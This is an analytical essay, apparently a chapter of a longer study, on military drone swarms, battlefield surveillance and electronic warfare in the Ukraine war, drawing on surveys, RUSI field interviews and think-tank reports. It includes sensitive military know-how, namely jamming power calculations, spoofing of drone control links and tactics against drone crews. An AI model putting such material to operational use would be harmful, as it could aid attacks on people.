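In *Analyse der Entwicklungstreiber militärischer Schwarmdrohnen durch Natural Language Processing*, Mundt (2022) counted scientific papers on military drone swarms. He downloaded 946 records from Lens.org, a database of scholarly work, for papers published since 2003 whose title or abstract contained "swarm", a word for drone and a military word. Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts left 845. Software then picked out the most characteristic terms for each country, among which "network", "algorithm" and "task" ranked high. It also sorted the papers into three groups by similarity, but the groups overlapped. The number of papers peaked in 2019 and 2020 and then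 fell.

The United States ranked first among countries, followed by Britain and Germany, but only 360 records listed a country. The country listed seems to have been the country of publication, which may be why the Netherlands and Switzerland, where several large scientific publishers have their offices, came fourth and fifth.

Mundt's collection includes only papers that contain the word "swarm", so it can't show whether researchers neglect ordinary drones. The papers' dates place the peak of research on military swarms before the war in Ukraine made small drones famous, so footage from that war can't have drawn engineers to the subject.

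### Images and stories

The most popular explanation is that swarms look good. Many machines moving together suit a film or a headline and easily suggest a story. The work that keeps ordinary drones flying is much less striking on camera, because it consists of changing frequencies, replacing motors and filling in forms for lost aircraft. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian brigade loses tens of Mavic-type drones a day, and by some estimates engineers' work accounts for half of a drone's success.

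At a conference in Lviv, Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the news agency AFP that swarms are "totally overhyped" because of the science-fiction plot and the picture they offer. Kyiv Post carries the AFP report under the title *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. Azhnyuk may be right, but he heads The Fourth Law, which sells autonomy for single drones and may compete with swarm developers for money.

Heffernan (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons in Fiction and the Fiction of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that describing autonomous weapons as if they came from a *Terminator* film distracts people from the arms trade that produces them. Bode and Huelss argue that futuristic images hide the automation that armies have already been gradually adding to weapons. These scholars do not measure how much such portrayals affect the debate.

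Surveys come closer to measuring the influence of stories about AI in war. For another chapter of the book that contains Heffernan's essay, Bode and Mohan commissioned an online YouGov survey, in English, of 510 adults in India in January 2023. They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which ones people knew and which had influenced them most. The most familiar, known to 395 respondents, was a hopeful story of smarter weapons that attack and protect on their owners' behalf. It was also the one most often chosen as most influential, by 35 per cent, while 25 per cent chose the story of a machine uprising. Only 5 per cent said that none of the four had influenced them. Many named Indian films without being prompted, including *Robot* (2010), in which an android builds an army of copies of itself that fights government troops much as a swarm would.

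People are poor judges of what has influenced them, though, and Bode and Mohan call their own findings on attitudes to regulation inconclusive. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a stricter test on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" in only some versions of the question. They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen, putting this to half the sample before the weapons questions and to the other half afterwards. Neither the term nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but they were a small minority.

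That is good evidence against the idea that films frighten the public into opposing these weapons. It is weaker evidence about attention, because Carpenter and Young measured opinions, not what people read or what editors chose to print. In a separate blog post, Carpenter accepts that the phrase "killer robots" seems to affect media coverage. Images may influence journalists without changing many readers' minds.

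The release of *Slaughterbots* fits the timing of coverage only loosely. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the film may explain a small rise in killer-robot articles' share of AI coverage in 2017. But that share had peaked in 2015, two years before the film, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was actively seeking press coverage. The share later fell partly because other writing about AI grew much faster. They counted 96 killer-robot articles in 2020, well above the nine-year average of about 53.

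Swarms may appeal to people partly because they are new. For *Semi-Reality of Threat*, Iaroshenko (2026) collected 150 articles from 72 English-language newspapers published between 10 September and 10 October 2025, when Russian drones entered Polish airspace and unidentified drones closed airports elsewhere in Europe. She used software to find the words that appeared most often within five words of "drone", then interpreted the patterns herself. They fell into three clusters: threat and intrusion, official response, and expertise. "Sightings" appeared 50 times, and many of the reports were unconfirmed.

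Her *Avoiding Escalatory Tone in News Coverage of Aerial Incidents in Europe* (2026) used a sample of the same size, from the same number of papers and almost the same weeks. In 59 per cent of the articles, journalists left the drones' origin open. They treated drones over Ukraine as routine and drones over the European Union as extraordinary. One report focuses on a single odd signal that a Polish soldier notices among "hundreds of other Russian drones". Similarly, a swarm would be more newsworthy than another quadcopter because few people have seen one in combat. The two analyses probably share most of their articles, so they count as one piece of evidence, and neither examined swarms separately.

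### Fear of the weapon itself

Carpenter argues that people fear killer robots because the robots are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. When she and Young let respondents explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most raised moral or tactical worries about letting a machine decide to kill.

The best recent survey partly supports her. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos run a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, in which the AI advised a human, acted with a human in the loop or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation rose. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

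People distinguished much less between the other uses. The best predictor of support across all six was believing that AI in general was beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. Principled opposition to letting machines kill mattered mainly for the fully autonomous case. Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not safely go without it.

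So the public is most uneasy about the use that campaigners talk about most, which makes the attention look less like a product of hype. The result applies only partly to swarms, because respondents were not asked about them, and a swarm whose operator approves each target would fall under a use that respondents minded less.

Older surveys are less consistent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, cites a 2015 American experiment in which 61 per cent supported autonomous weapons described as protecting soldiers and working better than the alternatives, while 41 per cent supported those described as offensive and no more effective. The review also cites a 2024 survey in Japan whose respondents had no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. If that were the usual pattern, fear of autonomy would explain very little of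 the attention swarms get.

### Selected footage

Drones film their own attacks, and crews choose what to release. Sandor Fabian, a former Hungarian special forces officer, argues in a commentary for the Modern War Institute that this gives the public a false picture. People share successful strikes but rarely post videos of drones that lost their signal, ran out of battery or dived at a decoy, so viewers see what he calls "a curated sample". The clips leave out what armies use to judge a weapon, such as the number of sorties, the success rate and how often crews have to replace it.

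Fabian gives no count of clips, so the explanation rests on commentary, although the mechanism is easy to believe. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a "visibility bias", in which people generalize from exceptional cases, but it says that footage and open-source reports from Ukraine cover failures as well as successes. It also describes a bias among soldiers, whose judgments of drones can be right for their own sector but not for the whole front. A unit facing little jamming may conclude that small drones are highly effective, while a unit under heavy jamming finds the same drones fragile.

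However, people who drew their idea of drone war from these clips would overrate the piloted FPV drone, because the typical clip shows one drone hitting one target and swarm attacks hardly appear. The selection of footage can explain why strikes get more attention than reconnaissance, jamming and repair work. It can explain interest in swarms only if viewers who see one drone destroy a tank then imagine what a hundred could do together, which is plausible but a guess.

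The size of the selection effect is easier to check. Comparing the clips a unit released with its full flight log would show how many failures it left out. If failures made up a similar share of both, Fabian's explanation would be wrong.

### Loose vocabulary

Some of the coverage of swarms is about ordinary drones, because reporters sometimes mislabel a salvo, such as a raid by three hundred Shaheds, as a swarm.

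Veselov says this happens routinely. Iaroshenko lists "to swarm" with "attack" and "frighten" among the frequent metaphors in her newspaper sample, but gives no figure for it. The word had nothing to do with coordination in those articles, since in many cases the authorities had not established that there was a drone.

Professionals also use terms carelessly. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, published in March 2026 by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, criticises briefings and planning that conflate "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". Vagueness can also be useful. Heffernan cites work by Bächle and Bareis on the American and Chinese debates, in which they argue that blurring "automatic" with "autonomous" undermines meaningful regulation of such weapons.

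A researcher could easily test this explanation by checking how many of a few hundred news articles that use the word "swarm" describe drones that share information or reassign tasks. If most did, loose vocabulary would not matter much. Neither Iaroshenko nor Imbrie and colleagues did this. Even a clear result would not explain why reporters choose "swarm" over the shorter "raid". They probably do so because "swarm" creates a more vivid image.

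### Interests

Firms can win contracts and investors by promising swarms, and a promise costs much less than a working system. The best-documented example is Kronshtadt, a private Russian drone maker that depends mainly on state contracts and is known for the Orion, a large reconnaissance drone that can also carry weapons. Bondar (2026) describes the case in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

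From 2021 the company promoted a system in which an operator would plan the mission and choose the targets while software flew several drones and divided the work among them. It also presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would command up to ten small drones. The drones would exchange data continuously, take over one another's tasks and pass on the role of leader during the flight. If this had worked, the group would have met most definitions of a swarm.

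In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another drone manufacturer, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At the Army-2024 exhibition it showed an updated airframe for Grom but gave no evidence that the aircraft was ready for use. Bondar found no public proof that Russia had ever fielded the swarm, and the Ukrainian military personnel whom CSIS consulted could not confirm any use of it. Since Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat, she concludes that the swarm never got beyond a concept. By August 2025 industry observers described the company as close to bankruptcy, after it had lost a strategic investor, run up debts and been sued by its subcontractors.

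The case shows how long a swarm claim can last without a product. It is weaker evidence of motive, because Bondar worked from open sources and interviews, and Kronshtadt's engineers may have believed in their plan. The publicity did not save the company.

Swarmer's software, by contrast, has flown in combat. The company listed on the Nasdaq in 2026, so it has an obvious reason to want investors excited about its market. Yet its American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the technology was "definitely not at the point" where people could trust it to decide what is a valid target, and that the company wanted humans to keep that decision. A firm that cared only about hype would be unlikely to volunteer this, though it may also reassure customers.

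Azhnyuk also has a commercial interest, but his is in autonomy rather than swarms. He told AFP that autonomy is like Microsoft Word, and that people who concentrate on swarms are obsessing over the button for italics. He called full autonomy, which his own firm is pursuing, "the Manhattan Project of our era".

Fabian adds that defence companies compete for contracts and that policymakers want visible signs of modernisation. He gives no figures, and the claim that armed forces promote swarms to win bigger budgets also rests on commentary. Ukrainian officers are interested in swarms because they are short of soldiers. Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, told AFP that the main purpose of swarms was to save his servicemen's lives. Yury Fedorenko, a military expert, told the Lviv conference that everyone he speaks to wants to see swarms.

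Campaigners seek attention, and the peak of killer-robot coverage in 2015 coincided with their outreach, which suggests that they sometimes get it. Imbrie and colleagues found that such articles named Elon Musk more often than anyone else, and Musk had signed an open letter, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban. Carpenter replies that campaigners channel a concern the public already has. Her experiment with Young supports her on public opinion but does not test whether campaigners influence press coverage.

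Interests are a limited explanation for the attention swarms get, because almost everyone in the debate has them. Swarm sellers, sellers of rival products, generals and campaigners all have something to gain, and they disagree with one another. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether the speaker is right.

### Attention as preparation

It also makes sense to discuss swarms before they are common, because rules and defences take years to develop and a government that waits until a weapon is in wide use will be late with both. The Geneva talks began in 2014, but governments did not agree even to start developing rules until November 2026.

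Lebedenko told AFP that his forces had small but growing swarm projects and that mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were in the testing phase. Bondar is sceptical about Kronshtadt but concludes that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them. Observers have also seen V2Us fly in groups, apparently using visual markings to coordinate.

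This is a strong argument against the view that interest in swarms is only a taste for science fiction, but it is a better argument for paying attention to autonomy than to swarms. The V2U would matter for the Geneva rules even if every one flew alone, and respondents to the nine-country survey disliked autonomous killing most, with or without coordination. Bode and Huelss's warning also applies, since a government that prepares for a dramatic future weapon may overlook the small steps by which existing weapons become autonomous.

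Fabian wants armies to spend at least as much on electronic warfare as on drones, which is sensible while most drones depend on a radio link or satellite navigation. Jamming doesn't work against a drone that needs neither, so the defender has to shoot it down or catch it. That changes what armies should buy now, whether or not the drones cooperate.

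## What field interviews show about surveillance and sensing

Much of the evidence that surveillance matters more than swarms comes from researchers who have visited Ukrainian brigades and asked how they fight. RUSI, the London institute where Tollast works, has published some of the most detailed accounts, largely by its land-warfare specialist Jack Watling.

### How the researchers worked

Watling and Reynolds drew on visits to Ukraine in November 2024 and January 2025 for their paper *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025). They spent time with two air assault brigades, a marine brigade, a mechanised brigade, a light infantry brigade and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts. They call the paper "a series of field notes" and ask readers to consider it alongside other analysis.

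Watling (2025) returned to the subject that October in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, with a more selective group of units. He observed three assault units, two regiments that specialise in drones and two brigades that try out new equipment, and kept in regular contact with brigades holding the line. He spoke to people from platoon level up to the operational headquarters, and to the defence ministry offices that test new equipment. To protect operations, he left out the units' names and the quantities of equipment they plan for. He chose units that had done unusually well, and warns that most of the Ukrainian army does not fight as they do.

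*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, RUSI, August 2026) draws on interviews with four specialists on the Russian armed forces and two serving Ukrainians, as well as strike data, press reports and Russian military journals. A US European Command programme paid for the study. It is more recent than the fieldwork and covers the Russian side more fully, but its evidence is further from the front.

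A visitor to a command post can learn things that videos and loss records don't show, such as why gunners hold their fire or what commanders have stopped attempting. Watling also checked what people told him against footage, Ukrainian statistics and damage assessments. But other researchers can't repeat the interviews because the units are unnamed, and officers who talk to a Western institute have a reason to stress what they need from Western governments. Figures from interviews can also be unreliable. Watling reports losses of about 5 per cent in successful assaults over favourable ground, against up to 50 per cent in failed assaults that did not use the same methods. He notes in a footnote that these figures come from two commanders who had both developed the tactics. Interviews like these are good evidence of how a practice works, but much weaker evidence of how common or effective it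 is.

### What the drones can see

Watling and Reynolds found that by early 2025, drones did almost all the reconnaissance at the front. A battalion (several hundred soldiers) kept four to six of them in the air. Drones gave almost complete visibility within 3 km of the line and thinner coverage from there to about 15 km. Beyond that, out to about 40 km, crews sent a drone only when someone wanted a particular place watched.

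A fixed-wing reconnaissance drone stays up for two or three hours, so keeping one on watch around the clock takes eight to twelve flights a day. Keeping four to six on watch would take 32 to 72. Quadcopters would need more flights because they have to land for new batteries much sooner.

Ukrainian planners now divide the battlefield accordingly. They described to Watling a "contested zone", usually some 15 km across, where troops are in contact and exposed and must fight to bring up food and ammunition. The "middle battle area" extends about 30 km beyond it and contains the enemy drones and guns that can affect the contested zone. Reserves, depots and anything else that may matter later count as "deep". If the two armies meet near the middle of the contested zone, the far edge of the middle battle area is 35 to 40 km from the line of contact, about as far as Watling and Reynolds found crews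 sending drones on request.

Analysts call this battlefield transparency. *At the Other Side of the Hill* (2024), a study from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), describes it as unprecedented in scale, though its subtitle also warns of "false promises". One sign of its effect is that Ukrainian surveillance came to detect far fewer Russian tanks. It detected 23 within 70 km of the whole front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023. Losses and better hiding must explain some of the drop, but Watling also found that Russia had stopped using tanks routinely and saved them for deliberate attacks.

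The dangerous area seems to have kept growing. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (May 2026) puts the "kill zone", where drones are dense enough to threaten anyone who moves, at 15 to 25 km from the front line. That distance depends on strike drones as well as cameras.

### One engagement, step by step

The RUSI papers describe most of what happens when a drone crew finds a target such as a howitzer in a treeline. Holland Michel's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020), a study for Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, describes the rest, though many of its examples involve larger drones.

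Detection often begins without a drone. Radio receivers pick up a signal, or records of earlier shelling suggest that guns keep firing from the same wood, so the drone crew knows where to look. Such hints save a great deal of time because a zoomed-in camera shows very little ground at once, a view American crews compare to looking through a soda straw. The drone may then pick up a muzzle flash, or a warm shape at night.

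Someone then has to identify the shape. Russian crews have sometimes used two drones for this. One flies high and searches for possible targets, and the other goes in low for a close view and directs the fire. Even long observation can lead to a wrong identification. In September 2016, American Reaper drones, which are far larger than anything a front-line team launches, circled a Syrian base for two days. Their crews still mistook the Syrian soldiers there for Islamic State fighters, and jets killed more than 60 of them. Holland Michel argues that watching a target for so long can make people too confident that they have understood it.

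The crew then passes the target's coordinates to whoever will attack it, and may also share the live video. A US Army handbook cited by Holland Michel put the time between a small Russian drone spotting a target and accurate shellfire at 10 to 15 minutes during the fighting in Ukraine before 2020. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that the timing was much less consistent in 2022. Russian shells hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still setting up, but other soldiers recalled a gap of nearly three hours between detection and fire.

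Watling's interviewees considered drones the most efficient way to destroy many lightly protected targets, though eight to ten artillery rounds would usually work as well. Against anything dug in they preferred laser-guided shells, because a small drone rarely carries enough explosive. Bad weather and heavy jamming favour ordinary artillery, which needs no radio link. Before firing, Ukrainian gunners check whether a Russian drone is watching them, and normally wait if one is.

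Correction means adjusting aim after a miss. The drone crew sees where the shell landed and tells the gunners how far off it was and in which direction. In US Marine Corps exercises, software instantly calculated the distance and bearing between the impact point and the target. A laser-guided shell doesn't need this correction, because it steers towards a spot of laser light that a drone or a soldier holds on the target. But the spot has to stay visible until impact, and low cloud has caused problems for Russia's laser-guided Krasnopol shells.

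The last step is damage assessment. The same drone often stays to film the result, and its operator calls for another attack if the gun is still intact. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe a Russian version that uses two kinds of drone. A reconnaissance drone that can fly for four hours finds the target and relays the control signal for a Lancet, a strike drone that can fly for only about 40 minutes. The reconnaissance drone's operator watches the Lancet hit or miss and orders another if necessary. By 2024, Russian units were sending one Lancet after another and sometimes turning to laser-guided artillery if they all failed.

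Drone footage also makes damage assessment look more reliable than it is. Ukrainian intelligence analysts estimate that drone strikes have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as publicly claimed. Many of the guns that drones hit were only damaged, and Russian crews later recovered and repaired them.

### What else the pictures are for

Much of this video never leads to a shot. In January 2025, brigade staffs near Pokrovsk told Watling that if they see Russian troops gathering for an attack, they can mine the likely route before it begins.

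FPV crews also depend on other people's observations, and sometimes help keep them accurate. In the assaults that Watling studied, staff spent days mapping the defenders' positions, and the map would become useless if the defenders moved. Just before the assault, FPV pilots therefore kept drones flying over those positions, often with no particular target, to deter the defenders from leaving.

Commanders also use drones to watch their own soldiers. When Ukrainian infantry move, a drone from the company command post usually follows them, and the staff use its view to coordinate the infantry with artillery, jamming and air defence. Drones watch over the ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers, so that a robot can stop or take cover if a Russian drone appears. Russian command posts also use drones to guide small groups of infantry towards Ukrainian positions.

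Watling calls continuous observation, shared across the force, the most transformative element of the war, but he also found that Ukrainian drone operators "can see far more targets than they can hit". Senior officers in the drone regiments told him that they used FPVs very inefficiently because they had no alternative, and that they could do much more with a wider range of weapons. A unit in this position would gain more from spending additional money on shells than on another camera. Units that have lost their drones or crews would reasonably choose differently.

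### Drones that never fire

Holland Michel argues that the public pays attention to the wrong drones. In August 2014, a small camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy. By his account, the precise artillery fire that followed destroyed more than 200 vehicles. The attack received little international coverage, while Reuters, the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and CNN all reported an American drone strike that killed five people in a house in Datta Khel, Pakistan, that same month. At the time of his study, only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drones were confirmed users of armed ones, not counting single-use drones with a warhead.

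His best numbers come from Turkey's four-month campaign around Afrin in Syria in 2018. Turkey's TB2 drones, which can carry missiles, killed 449 people directly, or 11 per cent of the campaign's recorded dead. Other weapons killed another 680, or 17 per cent, in strikes on targets that TB2s had found. These are official figures from Turkey's state news agency, and a TB2 is a much larger aircraft than a Mavic. We also can't tell from them how many of the 680 would have died without the drones, because pilots and artillery observers were finding targets long before drones could. Still, counting only the people killed by a drone's own missiles can miss more than half of the deaths in which the drone played a part.

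This matters for the rules governments are starting to draft. Holland Michel points out that the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons exempted unarmed drones. Software that picks out targets in a video feed could therefore spread through surveillance drones with little scrutiny, even though its output determines whom the artillery shells. A treaty that used Russell's definition of an autonomous weapon would leave the same gap.

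### Sensors without cameras

According to Watling, the most reliable way to follow enemy positions and drones without transmitting is electronic intelligence, which means detecting and locating radio signals. Receivers pick up signals from command posts, drone links and jammers, and staff use these to decide where to send a camera drone. Some units also intercept video from Russian drones and so learn what the drones are targeting.

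Radio receivers cannot find a soldier who stays off the air or a drone on a fibre-optic cable. Acoustic sensors fill part of this gap, using microphones spread over the ground to pick up the noise of engines and rotors. Units that combine them with radio receivers get dependable early warning of drones. Radar can find objects that emit nothing, and it doesn't need daylight. But an ordinary radar transmits, so the enemy can locate it, and its crew has to keep moving. Passive radar avoids this by using signals from other transmitters.

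No one of these sensors is enough, so brigades use software to sort, compare and combine their data. Satellite communications let scattered units contribute. Ukrainian brigades that combine electronic, acoustic and radar detection can track threats in the air across their whole area. Data from one sensor can also show where to send another. A radio signal from a farmhouse is weak evidence on its own, but a drone sent to look may find an antenna and a generator.

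A merged picture still has to be interpreted. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an article in the Defence Horizon Journal, argues that raw data is not usable intelligence and that the hard part is understanding what the enemy intends. Surveillance might show forty soldiers moving into a village without showing whether they are preparing an attack, replacing tired troops or creating a diversion.

Automation is beginning to connect sensors directly to weapons. In April 2018 the American manufacturer AeroVironment demonstrated a hand-launched reconnaissance drone, the Puma, that automatically passed a target to a Switchblade strike drone. This made attacking a fast-moving boat much quicker. The two drones shared information, as drones in a swarm would, but each had a fixed job, with no tasks to reassign. Armies that improve the link between reconnaissance and strike drones would be building part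 of what a swarm needs, even if they had no interest in swarms.

### The fight over the view

Because observation matters so much, each side works hard to stop the other from observing. In the method Watling describes, attackers begin an assault by surveying the enemy's guns, air defences, drone crews and supply routes. Before the survey, they must thin out the enemy's reconnaissance drones, which would otherwise help to find and kill the crews doing it.

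Forces can stop a reconnaissance drone by jamming it or flying another drone into it. Ukrainian forces found FPV drones the most efficient weapon against reconnaissance aircraft that fly slowly below the clouds. They use purpose-built interceptors with radar guidance against one-way attack drones, which often fly higher. An interceptor pilot has to know where to fly, which is one reason the networks of receivers, microphones and radars matter so much.

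Interception favours the defender financially because, by the KSE Institute's figures, an interceptor costs about a tenth as much as its target. A crew could miss nine times, hit on the tenth attempt and still break even. Each reconnaissance drone shot down also leaves a gap in the other side's surveillance until a replacement arrives. Watling advises armies to expect steady, moderate losses of reconnaissance drones, and says that interception and bad weather together can open local gaps in what the enemy sees.

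The other approach is to attack the drone crews. A reconnaissance crew's equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes, so the crew cannot leave quickly, and its antennas emit signals that Russian forces try to detect. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans examine Rubicon, a Russian unit set up to develop new drone tactics. Its main targets near the front are drones and their crews, the radars that detect drones, jammers, communications equipment and supply routes. According to one press account they cite, Rubicon destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. That figure can't be applied to the whole front, and the press is more likely to report on a brigade with such heavy losses.

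Attacks on drone crews also reduce surveillance when they kill no one. Russian pressure has pushed Ukrainian crews further back, which Watling says shortens their reach and leaves fewer drones over the front. Crews who move back 5 km lose roughly 5 km of their view into Russian-held territory.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans expect the Russian army to keep stripping away its opponents' sensors even after it moves on from its current drones, perhaps using guided rockets or small cruise missiles in place of FPVs. They also note that Russia now has a large group of trained reconnaissance personnel with experience finding small, mobile targets, which it lacked in 2022.

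### Fog, cover and small groups

The interviews support the Institute for the Study of War's more cautious description of the battlefield as "partially transparent". Valerii Zaluzhnyi makes the strongest claim for visibility. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, he believes drones control the lower airspace so fully that either side will inevitably detect any concentration of attacking troops, near the front or in the rear.

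Weather is the most obvious limit. FPV drones do not fly in bad weather, and strong wind reduces the endurance of even expensive reconnaissance aircraft. Ukrainian assault units try to begin in poor weather, or at times of day when people and the ground are at similar temperatures and thermal cameras can barely tell them apart. Russian units also wait for bad weather before larger advances. The near-total visibility that Watling and Reynolds found battalions have within 3 km therefore depends on good conditions, which attackers try to avoid.

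Cover protects soldiers from drones less than one might expect. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes how Meskov, a soldier and drone pilot, ran into a building with others to escape an FPV drone. It followed them in, bounced off his helmet and exploded near his leg. This is one man's experience, and soldiers who hid successfully under a roof or in a treeline would have no such attack to report.

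Advances by small groups are the most serious problem for the idea of a transparent battlefield, because they would be impossible if drones saw and stopped everything. Watling describes Russian soldiers moving forward in groups of two to five, under sheeting that hides their body heat, until enough of them have gathered near a Ukrainian position to cut its supplies or attack it. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, attributes Russia's advances in the autumn of 2025 to infiltration and attacks by many small groups, together with a campaign from the air to block supplies. Russian forces took 8.8 square kilometres a day in October, 21 in November and 15 in December.

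They are also very slow. At the November rate, capturing an area the size of Greater London would take about two and a half months. Riddle's *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare* describes the same method as costly and gradual, and argues that it keeps up pressure on Ukraine without making a rapid advance possible. Russian groups that do get through often end up encircled, as Kaushal and Cranny-Evans note of the fighting around Kupyansk. So surveillance has made the front very hard to cross in the large formations that could exploit a gap, though not impassable.

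It is harder to say how often infiltration succeeds because the soldiers go unseen. Watling also blames a shortage of Ukrainian infantry, since a drone can watch a gap between two positions but cannot hold it. He observes that pilots see more targets than they can hit, which suggests that some groups get through despite being seen. Separating these causes would take records of how many groups the drones spotted, how many of those were attacked, and how many groups reached Ukrainian positions.

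Infiltrators can do damage even when drones find them. Watling says one purpose of these missions is to draw off Ukrainian surveillance. Drones searching the fields just ahead of Ukrainian trenches are not watching the roads and guns further back, and while they search, Russian units locate and attack their pilots.

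## What measurements show about jamming and other electronic attack

An army can also blind enemy drones or send them off course by attacking the radio signals they rely on. The evidence for this is more quantitative than the evidence on surveillance. A single equation describes the physics of a radio link, and Ukrainian officials have published counts of drones that disappeared before reaching a target.

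### Control and video links

In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the signal between a drone and its operator to a song playing from a speaker. The crudest way to spoil the song is to play something much louder, but a listener may still pick out the words. To spoil an Eminem track, the officer would rather play another rapper going at the same speed. Similarly, interference that resembles the real signal can disrupt it as much as far stronger noise.

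An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for control and one for video. The control receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is near the pilot, so a jammer beside the target is close to the control receiver and far from the video receiver.

Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. For a jammer and an operator transmitting on the same frequency with similar antennas, the textbook ratio at the drone is:

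jammer power ÷ control power = (jammer's watts ÷ operator's watts) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a 1 W operator is 8 km from the drone and a 10 W jammer is 1 km from it. The power ratio is 10 and the distance ratio is 8, so the jamming signal is 10 × 64 = 640 times as strong as the control signal. If the operator, the drone and the jammer are in a straight line, the ratio changes along the flight like this:

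| Distance to operator | Distance to jammer | Jammer power ÷ control power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8 km | 0.16 |
| 4 km | 5 km | 6.4 |
| 8 km | 1 km | 640 |
| 8.5 km | 0.5 km | 2,890 |

The control signal is stronger than the jamming signal only for about the first 2.2 km. Beyond that, the control signal keeps weakening and the interference keeps growing as the drone flies on. The drone also descends to attack, and rising ground or a row of trees can then block the pilot's signal even without a jammer. A drone is therefore most vulnerable to losing contact with its pilot just before it hits.

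The same jammer affects the video much less. If the drone transmits video at 1 W, the jammer's signal at the pilot's antenna, 9 km away, is only about eight times as strong as the video signal. Hills will often weaken the jamming further, since the jammer and the antenna are both near the ground. The pilot may therefore still receive clear video after losing control of the drone.

The calculation leaves out a great deal. An antenna that concentrates the operator's power toward the drone could improve the link tenfold. A jammer that doesn't know the exact frequency has to spread its power over a wider band, which wastes most of it. Radios also change frequency in flight, and links differ in how much interference they tolerate, so a ratio of 640 doesn't give the probability of losing the drone. The ratio is more useful for showing how quickly the odds change with distance.

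A drone's response to jamming depends on its software. Some drones fly on, while others return to where they last had a stable signal. Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit exploits the second response by switching its jammer on and off, which can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

Secret's unit has also spoofed control links by posing as the operator and sending false commands. For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controller and fall to the ground.

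### Satellite navigation

Satellite signals are much easier to jam than a pilot's commands, because the transmitter is so far away. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 km up and sends the equivalent of roughly 500 W towards the Earth. Since received power falls with the square of distance, a 10 W jammer 10 km from a drone delivers about 80,000 times as much power to its receiver as the satellite does. Receivers can use the signal's known code to recover it from much stronger noise, but most can't overcome that much jamming.

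A spoofed receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning, so the autopilot steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. A jammed receiver reports that it has lost its position, which lets the drone switch to another way of navigating.

Long-range drones have depended heavily on these signals, and jamming can help defenders without bringing a drone down. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit installed its jammer. The drones had begun to fly around it, which lengthens their routes and so reduces their reach. The maps come from the unit that runs the jammer, and they don't show whether the drones still reached their targets.

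### How many small drones jamming stops

The best-known figure comes from RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, published in May 2023, which put Ukrainian drone losses at approximately 10,000 a month. Russia then had at least one major electronic warfare system for about every 10 km of front, and its crews aimed them mainly at drones. The figure covers all drone losses, though people often cite it as though jammers had caused every one. The report says only that Russian interference with satellite navigation contributed to the losses.

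The figure of 10,000 drones lost a month is out of date. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in February 2025 that the country had produced 2.2 million FPV drones in a year, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That is more than 180,000 a month, and 10,000 is about one-twentieth of it. Molloy's figure for what Ukraine's forces used up in 2025 is higher still. Counting losses is also less useful now because an FPV drone is gone after one flight whether it hits a tank or falls into a field, so monthly consumption is no longer a good measure of jamming.

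Measuring the effect of jamming requires a record of why each flight failed. Few units have published such records, though Jakub Jajcay, who served with a Ukrainian FPV team, reported that jamming caused 31 per cent of its sorties to fail. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, cites Ukrainian experts who say that 70–80 per cent of drones are radio-controlled and susceptible to jamming. That is the share that could be jammed, and the newsletter warns readers that they expect more from electronic warfare than it can deliver.

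### Long-range drones that go missing

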